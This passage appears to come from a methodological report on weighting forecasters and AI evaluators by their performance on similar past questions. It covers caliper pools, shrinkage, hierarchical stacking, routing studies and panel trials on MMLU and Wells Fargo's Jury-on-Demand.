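Multiplying the average log score by n gives the sum of the log scores, so exp(nL_k) is the product of the probabilities that forecaster k gave to the outcomes of nearby cases. The weights are those Bayes' theorem would give if each forecaster started with an equal chance of being the right one and only nearby cases counted as evidence.

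The same average lead gives a model much more weight when it comes from more cases. With no nearby cases, two models get equal weight. If one has done better by an average of 0.1 per case, it gets 73% of the weight with 10 nearby cases and over 99% with 50.

The fallback to equal weights protects the method from relying on irrelevant cases. A common alternative, k-nearest neighbours, always uses the same number of past cases, even if the closest ones are very different from the new one. But the caliper method also throws away information. If a model has done badly in every other situation, it still gets a full share in a new one. (Shrinkage towards the overall record would avoid this.)

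With the caliper method, a short distance leaves few cases and a noisy score, while a long one includes less relevant cases. Oelrich and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome that depends on two variables, x₁ and x₂, and two models that each use only one of them. The models are equally good overall, so their overall records would not distinguish them. When both variables are near zero, the models make almost the same prediction, and the weights hardly matter. When x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 0, the model that uses x₁ is far better, and the caliper method detects this at a range of distances.

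A very long distance makes the weights more extreme because it brings in more cases. If two models are equally good overall and every past case counts, the gap between their summed scores drifts randomly, and eventually one gets nearly all the weight by chance. To prevent this, Oelrich and colleagues suggest replacing n in the weight formula with a separate number, τ. Setting τ to zero gives equal weights, and a very large τ selects a single model.

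### Inflation, interest rates and rented bicycles

Oelrich and colleagues compared the caliper pool with three alternatives. The first used equal weights. The second, the overall pool, used ordinary stacking, with one set of weights based on all past cases. The third was the local optimised pool, and its weights were fitted in the same way but only to nearby cases.

The researchers first applied the method to four statistical models' quarterly forecasts of US inflation, GDP growth and the Federal Reserve's main interest rate. They judged how similar quarters were by those three variables and a survey of purchasing managers. They used only four of eight possible variables because they had only about 150 quarters of past forecasts to learn from. They then applied the method to three models' forecasts of daily bicycle rentals. They judged how similar days were by temperature, humidity and wind.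 They also added a marker for Thanksgiving and Christmas because they expected people to behave differently on family holidays.

The table shows summed log scores. Higher scores are better, and they can be positive because the density of a continuous forecast can exceed 1. Only differences within a row are meaningful.

| Forecast | Equal weights | Overall pool | Local optimised pool | Caliper pool |
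|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (37 quarters) | −20.4 | −23.3 | −19.5 | −16.1 |
| GDP growth (37 quarters) | −31.4 | −28.9 | −27.6 | −28.2 |
| Interest rate (37 quarters) | 34.4 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 52.8 |
| Bicycle rentals (330 days) | 93.2 | 123.1 | 137.8 | 125.8 |

The case for local weights is strongest for inflation. The caliper pool's lead of 7.2 over the overall pool means it typically gave the actual outcome about 21% more probability density each quarter. The overall pool did worse than equal weights. It relied almost entirely on one model, which allowed for gradual changes in how the economy works and had the best record over the whole period. The local pools gave more weight to a decision-tree model in conditions where it was accurate, and weighted the models more evenly elsewhere.

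For interest rates, weighting models by past performance helped a lot, but accounting for the type of quarter didn't help further. All three weighted pools scored about 52, compared with 34.4 for equal weights. That would happen if the same models were better in nearly all conditions, since a model's overall record would then be as informative as its record in similar quarters. For GDP growth, the pools weighted by performance in similar quarters beat the pool weighted by overall performance by about one point over nine years, which is negligible.

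For bicycle rentals, the local optimised pool scored 14.7 higher than the overall pool, or about 5% more density per day. The caliper pool scored 2.7 higher, or less than 1% more density per day. The local pools did no better than the overall pool at first, even though they started with 200 days of forecasts to learn from. They did better only as more past forecasts accumulated.

Of the two local methods, the caliper pool was better on inflation and the optimised pool was clearly better on bicycles, where there were far more past cases. The ranking may have changed because the caliper weights concentrate on one model as nearby cases accumulate, even when a mixture would forecast better. On bicycles, the choice between local methods made nearly as much difference as the choice between local and overall weights.

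These results cover only four series over 37 quarters, so a few unusual quarters could affect the totals. The researchers set the weights and distances using only data from before each forecast, which makes the results more credible. But they chose the variables themselves, so the tests show how well local weights can perform when someone has a good idea of which conditions matter.

The "overall" pool in this study already used separate weights for inflation, GDP growth and interest rates. The corresponding choice for AI evaluators would be whether to divide an evaluator's record on code further, perhaps by the length or difficulty of the program. The study doesn't test whether one record covering all the subjects would have done worse.

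### Learning weights from 100,000 series

A forecaster with little history in a given situation can use evidence from other series that behave similarly. Pablo Montero-Manso and colleagues did this with FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging), which came second in the M4 competition of 2018. Competitors had to forecast 100,000 series, including business, financial and population data.

FFORMA weights and combines nine standard forecasting methods. To train it, its developers held back the end of each time series, ran all nine methods on the rest and recorded their errors. They also described each series with 42 features, such as its length, the strength of its trend and how seasonal it was. From these features and errors, a machine-learning model learned which weights worked best for which kinds of series. For a new series, FFORMA calculates the features and uses them to set the weights,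 so the methods don't need a record on that series.

FFORMA scored 0.838 on the competition's main error measure, where a simple benchmark scores 1 and lower is better. The organisers' plain average of three simple methods scored 0.898. Another entry, which took the median of four good methods with no learned weights, scored 0.848, about 1% worse than FFORMA. The entries combined different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, but it suggests that choosing good forecasters can provide most of the benefit of local weighting.

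### What the successful cases have in common

Local weights did best where the ranking of the forecasters changed with something that people could observe in advance. On inflation, the tree-based model was the best forecaster in some economic conditions but not in others. On interest rates, the weighted pools tied, even though the local pools judged which quarters were similar by the same four variables they used for inflation. A large gap in accuracy between forecasters is therefore a reason to weight them by some kind of record, but a local record is worth using only if the gap changes with conditions.

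The successful methods also had enough relevant cases, or a safe default when they didn't. The bicycle pools needed time to outperform the alternatives, and FFORMA could learn from 100,000 series. The caliper pool succeeded on inflation with a fairly short history, perhaps partly because it returned to more equal weights in unfamiliar conditions. The weights for economic questions in the Forecasting ACE data were based on few relevant cases, had no such default, and did worse than a plain average.

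Dividing questions by subject was not always the most useful approach. Much the same people were good at politics, policy and military affairs, so keeping separate records for the three would mainly have made each record shorter. The inflation pools divided a single subject by the state of the economy and did much better. Before splitting an evaluator's record, it is therefore worth checking on past questions whether the proposed types change which evaluator does best.

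## How can a short local record be used without being misled by it?

Anyone who splits an evaluator's record by type of question has to decide which past questions are similar to the new one. Usually few are, and an estimate based on ten or twenty questions can be badly wrong by chance. Shrinkage, which moves a noisy local estimate towards the overall one, prevents much of this error. The tester still has to check that weights based on the adjusted estimates work on questions that had no influence on them.

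### Which past questions count as similar?

Suppose an evaluator has to judge a long Python program that queries a database. The evaluator has been right on 90% of Python programs, 75% of database questions and 60% of long answers. The new program belongs to all three groups, and the figures alone don't show which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and usually treat it as a problem for defining probability as frequency. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main accounts of probability face versions of it too.

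Using only past questions with all three features may leave just two or three. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the trade-off with a life insurer estimating how likely a client, Alice, is to die within a year. Nobody else is identical to Alice in every way, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her. It can choose them in many defensible ways, and each gives a different death rate.

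Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about cases where someone has to make many predictions. Suppose an evaluator's record implies that it will be right on 90% of 300 new questions if past questions are sorted by subject, but on 70% if they are sorted by length. At least one figure must be wrong, and labelling about 50 of the new questions should show which. The tester can then correct the faulty method. Roth and Tolbert also recommend multicalibration, which requires predicted rates to match observed rates in each of many classes, including overlapping ones. The choice of classes can therefore be partly tested when a panel judges thousands of questions, but it remains a matter of judgment for a single unusual question.

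Testers can define similarity between questions with subject labels, which are easy to understand but coarse. They can also use text embeddings, lists of numbers that an AI model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The local record then consists of the past questions whose embeddings are closest to the new question's. Testers can also train a model to predict from a question's text how likely each evaluator is to be right.

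The best comparisons of these methods come from research on routing, the task of choosing which AI model should answer a question. Choosing which evaluator to believe is a different task, but it involves much the same statistical problem: predicting from past results which model will do best on a new question.

On familiar kinds of question, the choice of routing method hardly matters. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on five benchmarks. Using the model that had done best on the most similar past questions gave an average accuracy of 76.95%, compared with 77.01% for the best method. The methods had mostly learned which models were strong overall. Ten times as much training data, larger encoders and fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

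Even the best method trailed a perfect chooser, which picks a correct model whenever there is one, by at least 10 points on every benchmark. (This is too high a standard for evaluators. With pass-or-fail verdicts, a perfect chooser would be right every time two evaluators disagreed.)

*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) explains why labels and embeddings perform so similarly. It uses two collections of questions, RouterBench and SPROUT, each assembled from several existing tests. Of the 100 past questions closest to a new one, 95.5% on RouterBench and 97.3% on SPROUT came from the same test as the new one, so an embedding was mostly an indirect way of looking up the label.

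The methods differ much more on unfamiliar questions. When Torti and colleagues removed all past questions that came from the same test as the new one, the nearest neighbours came mostly from one other test, which was rarely the most informative. Choosing a model by nearest neighbours then scored 0.6615 on RouterBench and 0.7529 on SPROUT, where the score is answer quality minus a penalty for cost. Always using the best single model scored 0.6618 and 0.7575, so using the local records brought no improvement.

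Two changes helped. Averaging the models' results over all the known tests, with more weight on tests that the new question resembled, raised the scores to 0.7006 and 0.7603. Keeping the nearest-neighbour rule but representing each question by the internal state of a language model that had just read it raised them to 0.7007 and 0.7731. The neighbours found this way more often had the same answer format as the new question, though this didn't fully explain the improvement. People who test AI evaluators might also get better results by sorting questions by the form of the task as well as by subject.

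Embeddings can be misleading about new material. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) compares ways of predicting whether models would succeed on benchmarks absent from the predictor's training data. For GPT-4o, a predictor based on ratings of what each question demands had an AUROC of 0.826, a fine-tuned language model had 0.740, and a predictor based on embeddings had 0.398, which is worse than guessing. These figures are more relevant to how much to trust a model than to how much weight to give it relative to others, since a question that is hard for one model may be hard for all of them.

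For a short record, subject labels or a nearest-neighbour method are the sensible starting point. According to *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025), models' rankings on two questions agree less as the questions' embeddings get farther apart. Where nearby questions produce similar rankings, a nearest-neighbour method can need far fewer past cases than a trained predictor.

### Relevance and the number of cases

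Whether a narrow class is worth using depends on how much it differs from the wider one. Suppose an evaluator is right on a share p of all code questions, and its accuracy on database code differs from that by d. A tester who uses the record on all code will be wrong about database code by d. A tester who uses only the n past questions on database code avoids that error, but chance will typically put the estimate off by √(p(1 − p)/n). The narrow record is therefore better, on average, only when

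n > p(1 − p)/d².

If p is 80% and the true difference is 10 points, the narrow record is better once it has more than 16 questions. A 5-point difference requires more than 64 questions, and a 2-point difference more than 400. These figures ignore the small amount of noise in the wider record. Splitting a record is therefore worthwhile when differences are large, even if data are scarce, but it is usually better to ignore small differences.

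With more data, a class can include more past questions and still cover a narrower range. In *Test-time collective prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Guo and colleagues (2021) weight each model by the inverse of its mean squared error on the new case's neighbours, the past cases most similar to it. They prove that these weights approach the best possible ones for independent, unbiased models, as long as the number of neighbours grows with the data, but more slowly. If a tester sets the number of neighbours to the square root of the number of past questions, 100 past questions give 10 neighbours, the closest 10%, and 10,000 give 100 neighbours, the closest 1%.

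### How much can a short record show?

If an evaluator gets 16 out of 20 questions right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 58% to 92%, so it could be only slightly better than chance or one of the best evaluators available.

Comparing two evaluators takes even more data. For true accuracies p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of questions each must answer is

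n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For accuracies of 80% and 70%, n is about 290. Halving the gap roughly quadruples n, so telling 80% from 75% takes about 1,090 questions each. Telling 90% from 60% takes about 30.

The formula applies when each evaluator answers a separate random sample, so the tester would need 580 labelled questions to compare 80% with 70%. Testing both evaluators on the same questions requires fewer labels, because one set serves for both, and neither evaluator can benefit from drawing easier questions.

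Testing both evaluators on the same questions also usually takes fewer questions per evaluator, because evaluators tend to get the same ones right and wrong. Suppose both are right on 65% of questions, only the better one is right on 15%, only the weaker one on 5%, and neither on 15%. Their accuracies are still 80% and 70%, but now about 155 questions are enough to detect the difference. If their errors were independent, exactly one of them would be right on 38% of questions instead of 20%. The extra disagreement would mostly add noise, so the tester would need nearly 300 questions.

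Someone who only has to choose between two evaluators can accept less certainty than this. After 20 questions each, an evaluator that is right 80% of the time will have a better record than one that is right 70% of the time in roughly three cases out of four, if a coin toss settles ties. Using the measured accuracies to set weights is riskier. The optimal rule for independent votes, log(p/(1 − p)), should give an 80% evaluator a weight of 1.39. If that evaluator gets 19 out of 20 right, the formula gives it 2.94. It will get ten out of ten right about 11% of the time, and its weight will then be infinite, so it would outvote any number of evaluators with imperfect records.

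This problem gets worse when a tester picks the best of many evaluators. If ten evaluators are each right 75% of the time and each is tested on ten questions, the best score will average about 94%, and there is a 44% chance that at least one evaluator gets everything right. The winner will still be right only about 75% of the time on later questions. With 100 questions each, the winner's average score would fall to about 81.5%, still more than six points too high.

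Local records create more chances for this kind of luck. If the tester runs a separate ten-question test in each of eight subjects, the winners will on average include five or six different evaluators. The panel will seem full of specialists even though its members are equally good in every subject.

### Shrinkage towards the overall record

Shrinkage corrects for luck by treating the overall record as additional evidence about the local type. In the beta-binomial model, the tester acts as if the evaluator had already answered m questions of that type with its overall accuracy, μ. If it then gets k out of n real questions right, its estimated accuracy is

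(mμ + k)/(m + n).

The table shows the results for an evaluator with an overall accuracy of 85%, when the tester treats that figure as worth 40 questions.

| Local record | Raw accuracy | Share of the estimate from the local record | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 out of 10 | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| 10 out of 10 | 100% | 20% | 88% |
| 60 out of 100 | 60% | 71% | 67% |
| 600 out of 1,000 | 60% | 96% | 61% |

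A score of six out of ten is weak evidence that the evaluator is bad at this type of question, so it lowers the estimate only from 85% to 80%. A score of 60 out of 100 is much stronger evidence and lowers the estimate to 67%. The evaluator with a perfect ten gets a weight of 1.99 instead of an infinite one. If the ten equally good evaluators above had an overall accuracy of 75%, also worth 40 questions, the luckiest one's average score of 94% would shrink to an estimate of about 79%.

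The right value of m depends on how much the evaluator's true accuracy varies between types. If its accuracies have a standard deviation of s around μ, then

m = μ(1 − μ)/s² − 1.

Treating the overall accuracy of 85% as worth 40 questions assumes that s, the typical difference in accuracy between question types, is about 5.6 points. If s were 15 points, the overall record would be worth fewer than five questions, and a local record of six correct out of ten would give an estimate of 68%.

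A tester can estimate s from the records themselves by subtracting the variation due to chance. Suppose an evaluator averages 80% across many types, with 20 questions on each, and its scores on the different types have a standard deviation of 10 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points. Since variances add, s, the standard deviation of the true differences, is only about √(100 − 80), or 4.5 points. The overall record should then count as much as nearly 80 local questions, four times as many as each local record contains.

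Shrinkage can also hide a real weakness. The smallest Qwen3 model, for example, was right on about 78% of ordinary pairs of answers but did worse than chance on deliberately misleading ones. If a tester gave the 78% the weight of 40 questions and the model then got five out of ten misleading pairs right, the formula would put its accuracy on misleading pairs at 72%. The formula assumes that accuracy on a new type comes from the same range as accuracy on the others, which is not true of misleading questions. When the tester has reason to expect a type to be unusual, they should give the overall record less weight or collect more labels. It is also better to shrink towards a closer comparison where one exists. For a record on long database programs, that could be the record on all database programs instead of an average that includes essays.

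After a record of six out of ten, the 80% estimate also has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Someone setting relative weights can use the estimate as it stands, but someone deciding whether to skip a human check may want to know how low the accuracy could plausibly be.

### Hierarchical stacking

The beta-binomial formula estimates each evaluator's accuracy separately, so it doesn't account for overlap in their errors. Stacking accounts for this overlap because it fits all the evaluators' weights together. Yao and colleagues developed hierarchical stacking to let those weights vary by question type without relying too heavily on small samples.

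Fitting separate weights for every question type soon requires too many weights for the data. Yao (2019) warns in *Bayesian Aggregation* that the results have a large variance. One set of weights for eight models requires estimating seven numbers, since the eighth weight follows from the others, while separate sets for 50 types require estimating 350. A single set avoids this problem but ignores any real differences between types.

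Hierarchical stacking is a compromise between the two. It gives model k a score α_jk on type j and turns the scores into weights:

w_jk = exp(α_jk)/Σ_l exp(α_jl).

It then assumes that each model's scores on the different types come from a normal distribution with mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k. All types get the same weights if σ_k is zero for every model, and each type's weights depend only on that type's data if σ_k is very large. The method estimates μ_k and σ_k along with the scores, so the data from all types determine how far the weights on any one type can differ from the average.

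The estimated score is roughly a weighted average of the score that fits the local data best and the model's typical score:

α_jk ≈ (α_local/λ² + μ_k/σ_k²)/(1/λ² + 1/σ_k²),

where λ is the uncertainty in the local score, which falls with the square root of the number of local cases. For example, suppose two models usually get equal weight (μ = 0) and σ is 0.5. On one type of question, the local data alone would give the first model a score of 2, or 88% of the weight. If λ is 1, the estimate is only 0.4, and the model gets 60%. With 16 times as many cases λ falls to 0.25, the estimate rises to 1.6, and the model gets 83%.

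Yao and colleagues tested hierarchical stacking on a survey of 3,020 residents in an area of Bangladesh with arsenic in its drinking water. Five statistical models predicted whether households with unsafe wells would be interested in switching to a neighbour's. Only 7% of respondents had reached high school, so when the researchers let the models' weights vary freely by education level, chance largely determined the weights for that group, and nearly all the weights ended up close to zero or one. Hierarchical stacking pulled the group's weights back towards the average for all education levels. Over 50 random splits of the data, it had the best log score on new households and the smallest calibration error. Freely varying weights had the largest calibration error and did especially badly when they were based on only a few hundred households.

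A second test used polls from the 2016 US presidential election. Eight models forecast the results of state and national polls one week ahead, and the weights could vary across the 50 states. To allow for changes during the campaign, the researchers set the weights using only the previous four weeks of polls. Hierarchical stacking had the best average log score over the whole campaign. Using the same weights for all states came second, setting weights separately for each state came third, and choosing a single model came last.

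Hierarchical stacking did about as well as a single set of weights in states with few polls, and better in states with more. Separate weights did worst of the three methods whether states had few, a moderate number or many polls. They were unstable in places such as Rhode Island and South Dakota, but worked well in Florida and North Carolina close to election day, when there were plenty of polls. Hierarchical stacking's lead over the other methods was largest early in the year and shrank as polls accumulated and the models' forecasts became more alike.

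In a variant, Yao and colleagues let states with similar populations and voting histories share more information, which helped slightly where polls were scarce. A tester could do the same with types of question, drawing more on results from other legal questions than from maths when there are few results on contracts.

This result comes from only one election, and seven of the eight models were versions of the same polling model, so the size of the benefit may be very different for AI evaluators. Still, the methods ranked in the order the theory predicts. Yao and colleagues also advise against letting the weights depend on many features of a question at once. If there are M features, they suggest narrowing the prior for each in proportion to 1/√M. With 16 features, each prior would be a quarter as wide as it would be for a single feature.

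### Which questions should people label?

Human labels are often the most expensive part of a local record, and testers usually collect them for a random sample of questions. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose a more representative sample. Suppose a tester can afford 15 labels and wants to know how closely an evaluator's scores on 300 texts would follow human scores. The evaluator and several other AI models first score all 300 texts, which costs little. The tester calculates how strongly the evaluator's scores correlate with the other models' scores over the whole set, then draws 20 random samples of 15 texts and keeps the one whose correlation is closest to that figure. People label only that sample. The method assumes that if the evaluator's agreement with other models is typical in a sample, its agreement with people will be too.

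Unell and colleagues tested a method for choosing which items to label, using five models as evaluators on 15 sets of human ratings, with between 5 and 50 labels. Compared with random sampling, the method reduced the error in the estimated correlation by 18.7% on average, with reductions from 9.1% to 26.7% across four measures of agreement. It also needed 32.5% fewer labels on average to reach the same error. On a set of medical texts, 25 chosen labels were as informative as 50 random ones by one measure. If each label takes five minutes and experts are paid $500 an hour, using 25 fewer labels would save $1,041.67.

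The benefit is far from certain in any single use. Metric Match came closer to the truth than a random sample in only 53.8% of individual trials, and with 50 labels each method was about equally likely to be closer. The average error fell by much more than these results suggest, so the method may help mainly by avoiding very unrepresentative samples. It also estimates correlation, which isn't the same as accuracy, because an evaluator can rank essays exactly as people would and still fail far too many of them.

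Metric Match measures one evaluator at a time. A tester who only wants to know which of two evaluators to believe can often use far fewer labels. When two evaluators give the same pass-or-fail verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so labeling that question doesn't help the tester choose between them. In the earlier example, the tester needed about 155 questions to tell an 80% evaluator from a 70% one, but the two disagreed on only 20% of them, so the tester has to label only about 31. These labels can't show how accurate either evaluator is, because both may be wrong on some questions where they agree. The tester also needs a random sample to decide when a human should check the panel's verdicts.

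### Testing the weights on held-out questions

As with seed questions, the tester should set aside some labelled questions to test the weights, and use the rest to choose how to sort questions, how much to shrink and what the weights should be. The tester can then compare how the panel does on the held-out questions with local, overall and equal weights. Both baselines are necessary, because local weights could beat equal weights even if sorting the questions didn't help.

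The split has to keep related questions together. If ten questions concern the same program and five help to set the weights, the other five are too easy a test. If the mix of questions or the evaluators change over time, it is better to set the weights on earlier questions and test them on later ones. If the panel will face types of question that nobody has tested, the tester should hold out whole types. Torti and colleagues' nearest-neighbour rule was competitive with far more elaborate methods on familiar tests, and it was only when whole tests were held out that it proved no better than the best single model on new ones.

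When a tester reuses the held-out questions, luck can again decide which option looks best. If the tester tries ten ways of sorting questions and keeps the one with the best held-out result, that result will overstate how well that method works. The tester should either check the final choice on a further set of questions or choose the method before looking at any held-out results. When labels are too scarce for this, the tester can cross-validate instead, but has to repeat every choice, including how to sort the questions, for each split.

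The number of held-out questions needed to compare local and overall weights depends on how often they give different verdicts. With the three-evaluator panel from the worked example, they disagreed on 9% of questions, and local weights were right in four-fifths of those cases. About 240 held-out questions would give an 80% chance of detecting that gain of 5.4 points. People would have to label only the 22 or so on which the verdicts differed, whereas comparing log scores would require labels on all of them. If the weights disagreed on 3% of questions and local weights were right in two-thirds of those cases, the gain would be one point, and detecting it would take about 2,350 questions. A tester with only a few hundred questions could not confirm a gain that small, but would lose little accuracy by using the overall weights.

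## What happened when AI panels were weighted by question type?

On panels of AI models, local weights have usually matched or beaten good overall weights, though most gains were small. The gains were large when researchers deliberately put specialists on the panel, or when new questions closely resembled the ones used to learn the weights. The gains often shrank on unfamiliar questions, and in the most direct comparison the best single model did as well as the whole panel.

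### Weights from seed questions in each subject

Zheng and Zhang (2026) made that comparison in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*. They applied the idea of seed questions from Cooke's classical model to language models answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which offers four answers each, and the harder MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten. Each model gave a probability to every answer. In each subject, a random 20% of the questions served as seeds and the rest tested the panel. The researchers repeated this with five random splits.

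A model's weight in a subject is proportional to exp(τs), where s is its average log score on the seed questions in that subject. This is the caliper pool's formula with a fixed τ in place of the number of cases. The panel's answer is the one with the highest weighted average probability. The main tests set τ to 1, which makes a model's weight proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right answers on the seed questions, so a model with a mean of 60% gets twice the weight of one with a mean of 30%.

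The researchers call this Cooke weighting, but it leaves out the p-value, information score and cut-off in Cooke's formula. The models also answered the questions themselves instead of grading other answers, so the trial is a poor guide to evaluators of essays. It is a reasonable guide to evaluators of checkable answers, because an evaluator that can't solve a problem often can't mark it either.

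The table shows the percentage of questions each method got right. The panel of three consisted of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, and the panel of seven added four mostly weaker models.

| Method | Three models, MMLU | Three models, MMLU-Pro | Seven models, MMLU | Seven models, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 93.75 | 87.77 | 93.62 | 87.97 |
| Majority vote | 94.19 | 86.99 | 92.27 | 84.22 |
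| Equal averaging | 93.86 | 86.02 | 92.10 | 83.81 |
| Overall log score | 94.17 | 86.86 | 93.66 | 86.99 |
| Accuracy in the subject | 94.14 | 86.45 | 92.72 | 85.30 |
| Log score in the subject | 94.04 | 88.03 | 94.27 | 87.78 |

The two log-score methods differ only in whether the record covers one subject or all of them, so comparing them isolates the effect of local records. On MMLU-Pro, local weights led overall weights by 0.8 points with seven models and 1.2 with three. On MMLU, they led by 0.6 with seven models and trailed by 0.1 with three. The 0.8-point lead is larger than the variation between splits (standard deviations of 0.3 points for local weights and 0.2 for overall), but the five splits reuse the same questions, so they aren't independent.

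Weighting models by their log-score record at all helped much more than making that record local. With seven models on MMLU-Pro, switching from equal averaging to overall weights gained 3.2 points, four times the gain from switching from overall to local weights. Most of that 3.2-point gain came from limiting how much weak models hurt the panel. Adding the four extra models reduced performance by 2.2 points under equal averaging, but by only about a quarter of a point under local weighting.

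Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone got 87.97% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, slightly more than the seven-model panel did with any weights. It would have been easy to identify as the best model from the seed questions, so someone who only wanted right answers could have picked it and then made one call per question instead of seven.

The panel gave better probabilities than Claude, with an average log score of −0.558 using local weights and −0.583 using overall weights, compared with −0.601 for Claude. The locally weighted panel also gave a wrong answer with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for Claude. But equal averaging did just as well on that measure, so local weights don't explain the difference. Averaging models that disagree tends to lower the panel's confidence, even when it is right. The gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy averaged 17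 points for the locally weighted panel and 14 for Claude.

Weights based on accuracy in each subject scored only 85.30%, well below the overall log-score weights. Local records therefore don't help if the weights are badly chosen, but this result is weak evidence against local accuracy records because the accuracy weights seem to come from the same exponential formula, which leaves them nearly equal. On the seven-model panel, Claude was right 88% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 62%. With τ set to 1, the formula gives Claude about 16% of the weight and DeepSeek about 13%, when an equal share is 14%. Log scores spread the weights out more, giving Claude roughly 24% and DeepSeek 9%. The log-odds rule for independent votes would have separated the two models' weights much further.

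### How many seed questions were enough?

Zheng and Zhang also varied the number of seed questions per subject, using the seven-model panel on MMLU-Pro. With five per subject, overall weights scored higher than local weights, 86.52% to 85.85%. With fifty, local weights scored higher, 87.42% to 86.78%. Overall weights hardly improved with more seeds because, even with five per subject, they already drew on questions from every subject.

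Short records hurt the local weights because a single mistake has a larger effect on the average. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one seed question a probability of 1% instead of 100%. This lowers its total log score by 4.6. Before the weights are rescaled to add up to one, the mistake multiplies the model's weight by 0.40 if the score is averaged over five questions, and by 0.91 if it is averaged over fifty. With five seed questions, one confident mistake can therefore reduce a good model's influence in a subject by more than half.

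With so few cases, the original caliper pool would have kept the weights more equal, but a fixed τ lets five questions move the weights as far as fifty can. The trial didn't test shrinking each subject's score towards the model's overall score, which would probably have helped at five seeds, since overall weights were the better choice there.

The conditions otherwise favoured local weights. Seed and test questions came from the same subjects in the same collection, and each question had a subject label. Without those labels, or with test questions written by different people from the seed questions, a panel would need more seed questions to get the same benefit, if it got any.

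### Artificial specialists and corrupted experts

In real panels, models that are good at one subject tend to be good at others, which limits how much local weights can help. To see what happens when this isn't true, the researchers added artificial experts to the panels. The first kind was bad at every subject. Some gave random probabilities, some were confidently wrong and some always picked the same option. Overall weights worked nearly as well as local ones here, because a model that is bad at every subject also has a bad overall record.

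The second kind was good in some subjects and bad in others. The panel had three real models and five artificial ones. In one version, the artificial models were specialists, very accurate in biology, business or economics and unreliable elsewhere. In the other, they were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. The table shows the percentage of MMLU-Pro questions that each method got right.

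| Artificial experts | Test questions | Equal averaging | Overall log score | Accuracy in the subject | Log score in the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Biology | 98.08 | 94.60 | 98.26 | 98.95 |
| Specialists | Business | 97.94 | 88.43 | 99.37 | 100.00 |
| Specialists | Economics | 93.48 | 90.22 | 94.52 | 96.44 |
| Specialists | All subjects | 92.62 | 89.39 | 93.32 | 94.17 |
| Corrupted | Economics | 67.41 | 84.74 | 85.78 | 88.89 |
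| Corrupted | All subjects | 92.20 | 94.59 | 96.63 | 97.36 |

With specialists on the panel, overall weights did worse than equal weights. A business specialist fails most other subjects, so its poor overall record takes away its influence on business questions too. Local weights avoided this problem and beat overall weights by 4.8 points across all subjects. With corrupted experts, local weights beat overall weights by 2.8 points.

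Accuracy weights also beat overall log-score weights in every row, although they had lost by 1.7 points with real models. When abilities differ enough between subjects, the benefit of a subject-specific record can therefore outweigh the disadvantage of a crude formula.

These panels show that the method works as intended when specialists exist, but not how common specialists are, because the researchers created the specialists themselves. The gain of 0.8 points on the seven real models is a better guide to what to expect from an ordinary panel of general-purpose models. Larger gains are plausible for panels that mix general-purpose models with ones trained for a single job, such as checking code or safety.

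### Predicting when an evaluator will agree with people

The other detailed trial did involve grading. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLM Jury-on-Demand, a system developed at the bank Wells Fargo. For each text, the system predicts which evaluators are likely to agree with a human, instead of relying on subject labels.

Ten language models scored summaries, as well as answers based on retrieved documents. They scored each text for groundedness (whether the source supports it), relevance and completeness. For retrieval, relevance meant how well the retrieved passages fitted the question.

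1. It measures features of the source and the output, such as length, reading difficulty, the number of names and how close the topic is to finance or sport.
2. For each evaluator, a separate model made of decision trees uses those features to estimate the chance that the evaluator's score will be close to a human's. The researchers trained it on past texts that people had scored.
3. The system picks the K evaluators with the highest estimated chances and averages their scores, using the chances as weights.

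Suppose the three chosen evaluators have estimated chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and give scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 45%, 30% and 25%, so the panel's score is 1.2. Weights like these aren't far from equal, so which evaluators are chosen can easily matter more than how they are weighted.

The researchers chose K and the definition of "close" on one part of the data and tested the system on another. They repeated this with ten random splits. They measured success with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. If no scores are tied, it is the share of pairs of texts that the panel puts in the same order as people do, minus the share it puts in the opposite order. The table compares the system with the best of four fixed panels, the best single evaluator and a plain average of all ten evaluators.

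| Task | Jury-on-Demand | Best fixed panel | Best single evaluator | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: completeness | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Summaries: groundedness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Summaries: relevance | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Retrieval: completeness | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Retrieval: groundedness | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Retrieval: relevance | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

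The paper's main text reports that the system came first on all six tasks, but the full results in its appendix put it last of these four on the groundedness of summaries. On summaries generally, it was no better than a good fixed panel. (Choosing the best of four fixed panels after seeing the results favours the fixed panels slightly.)

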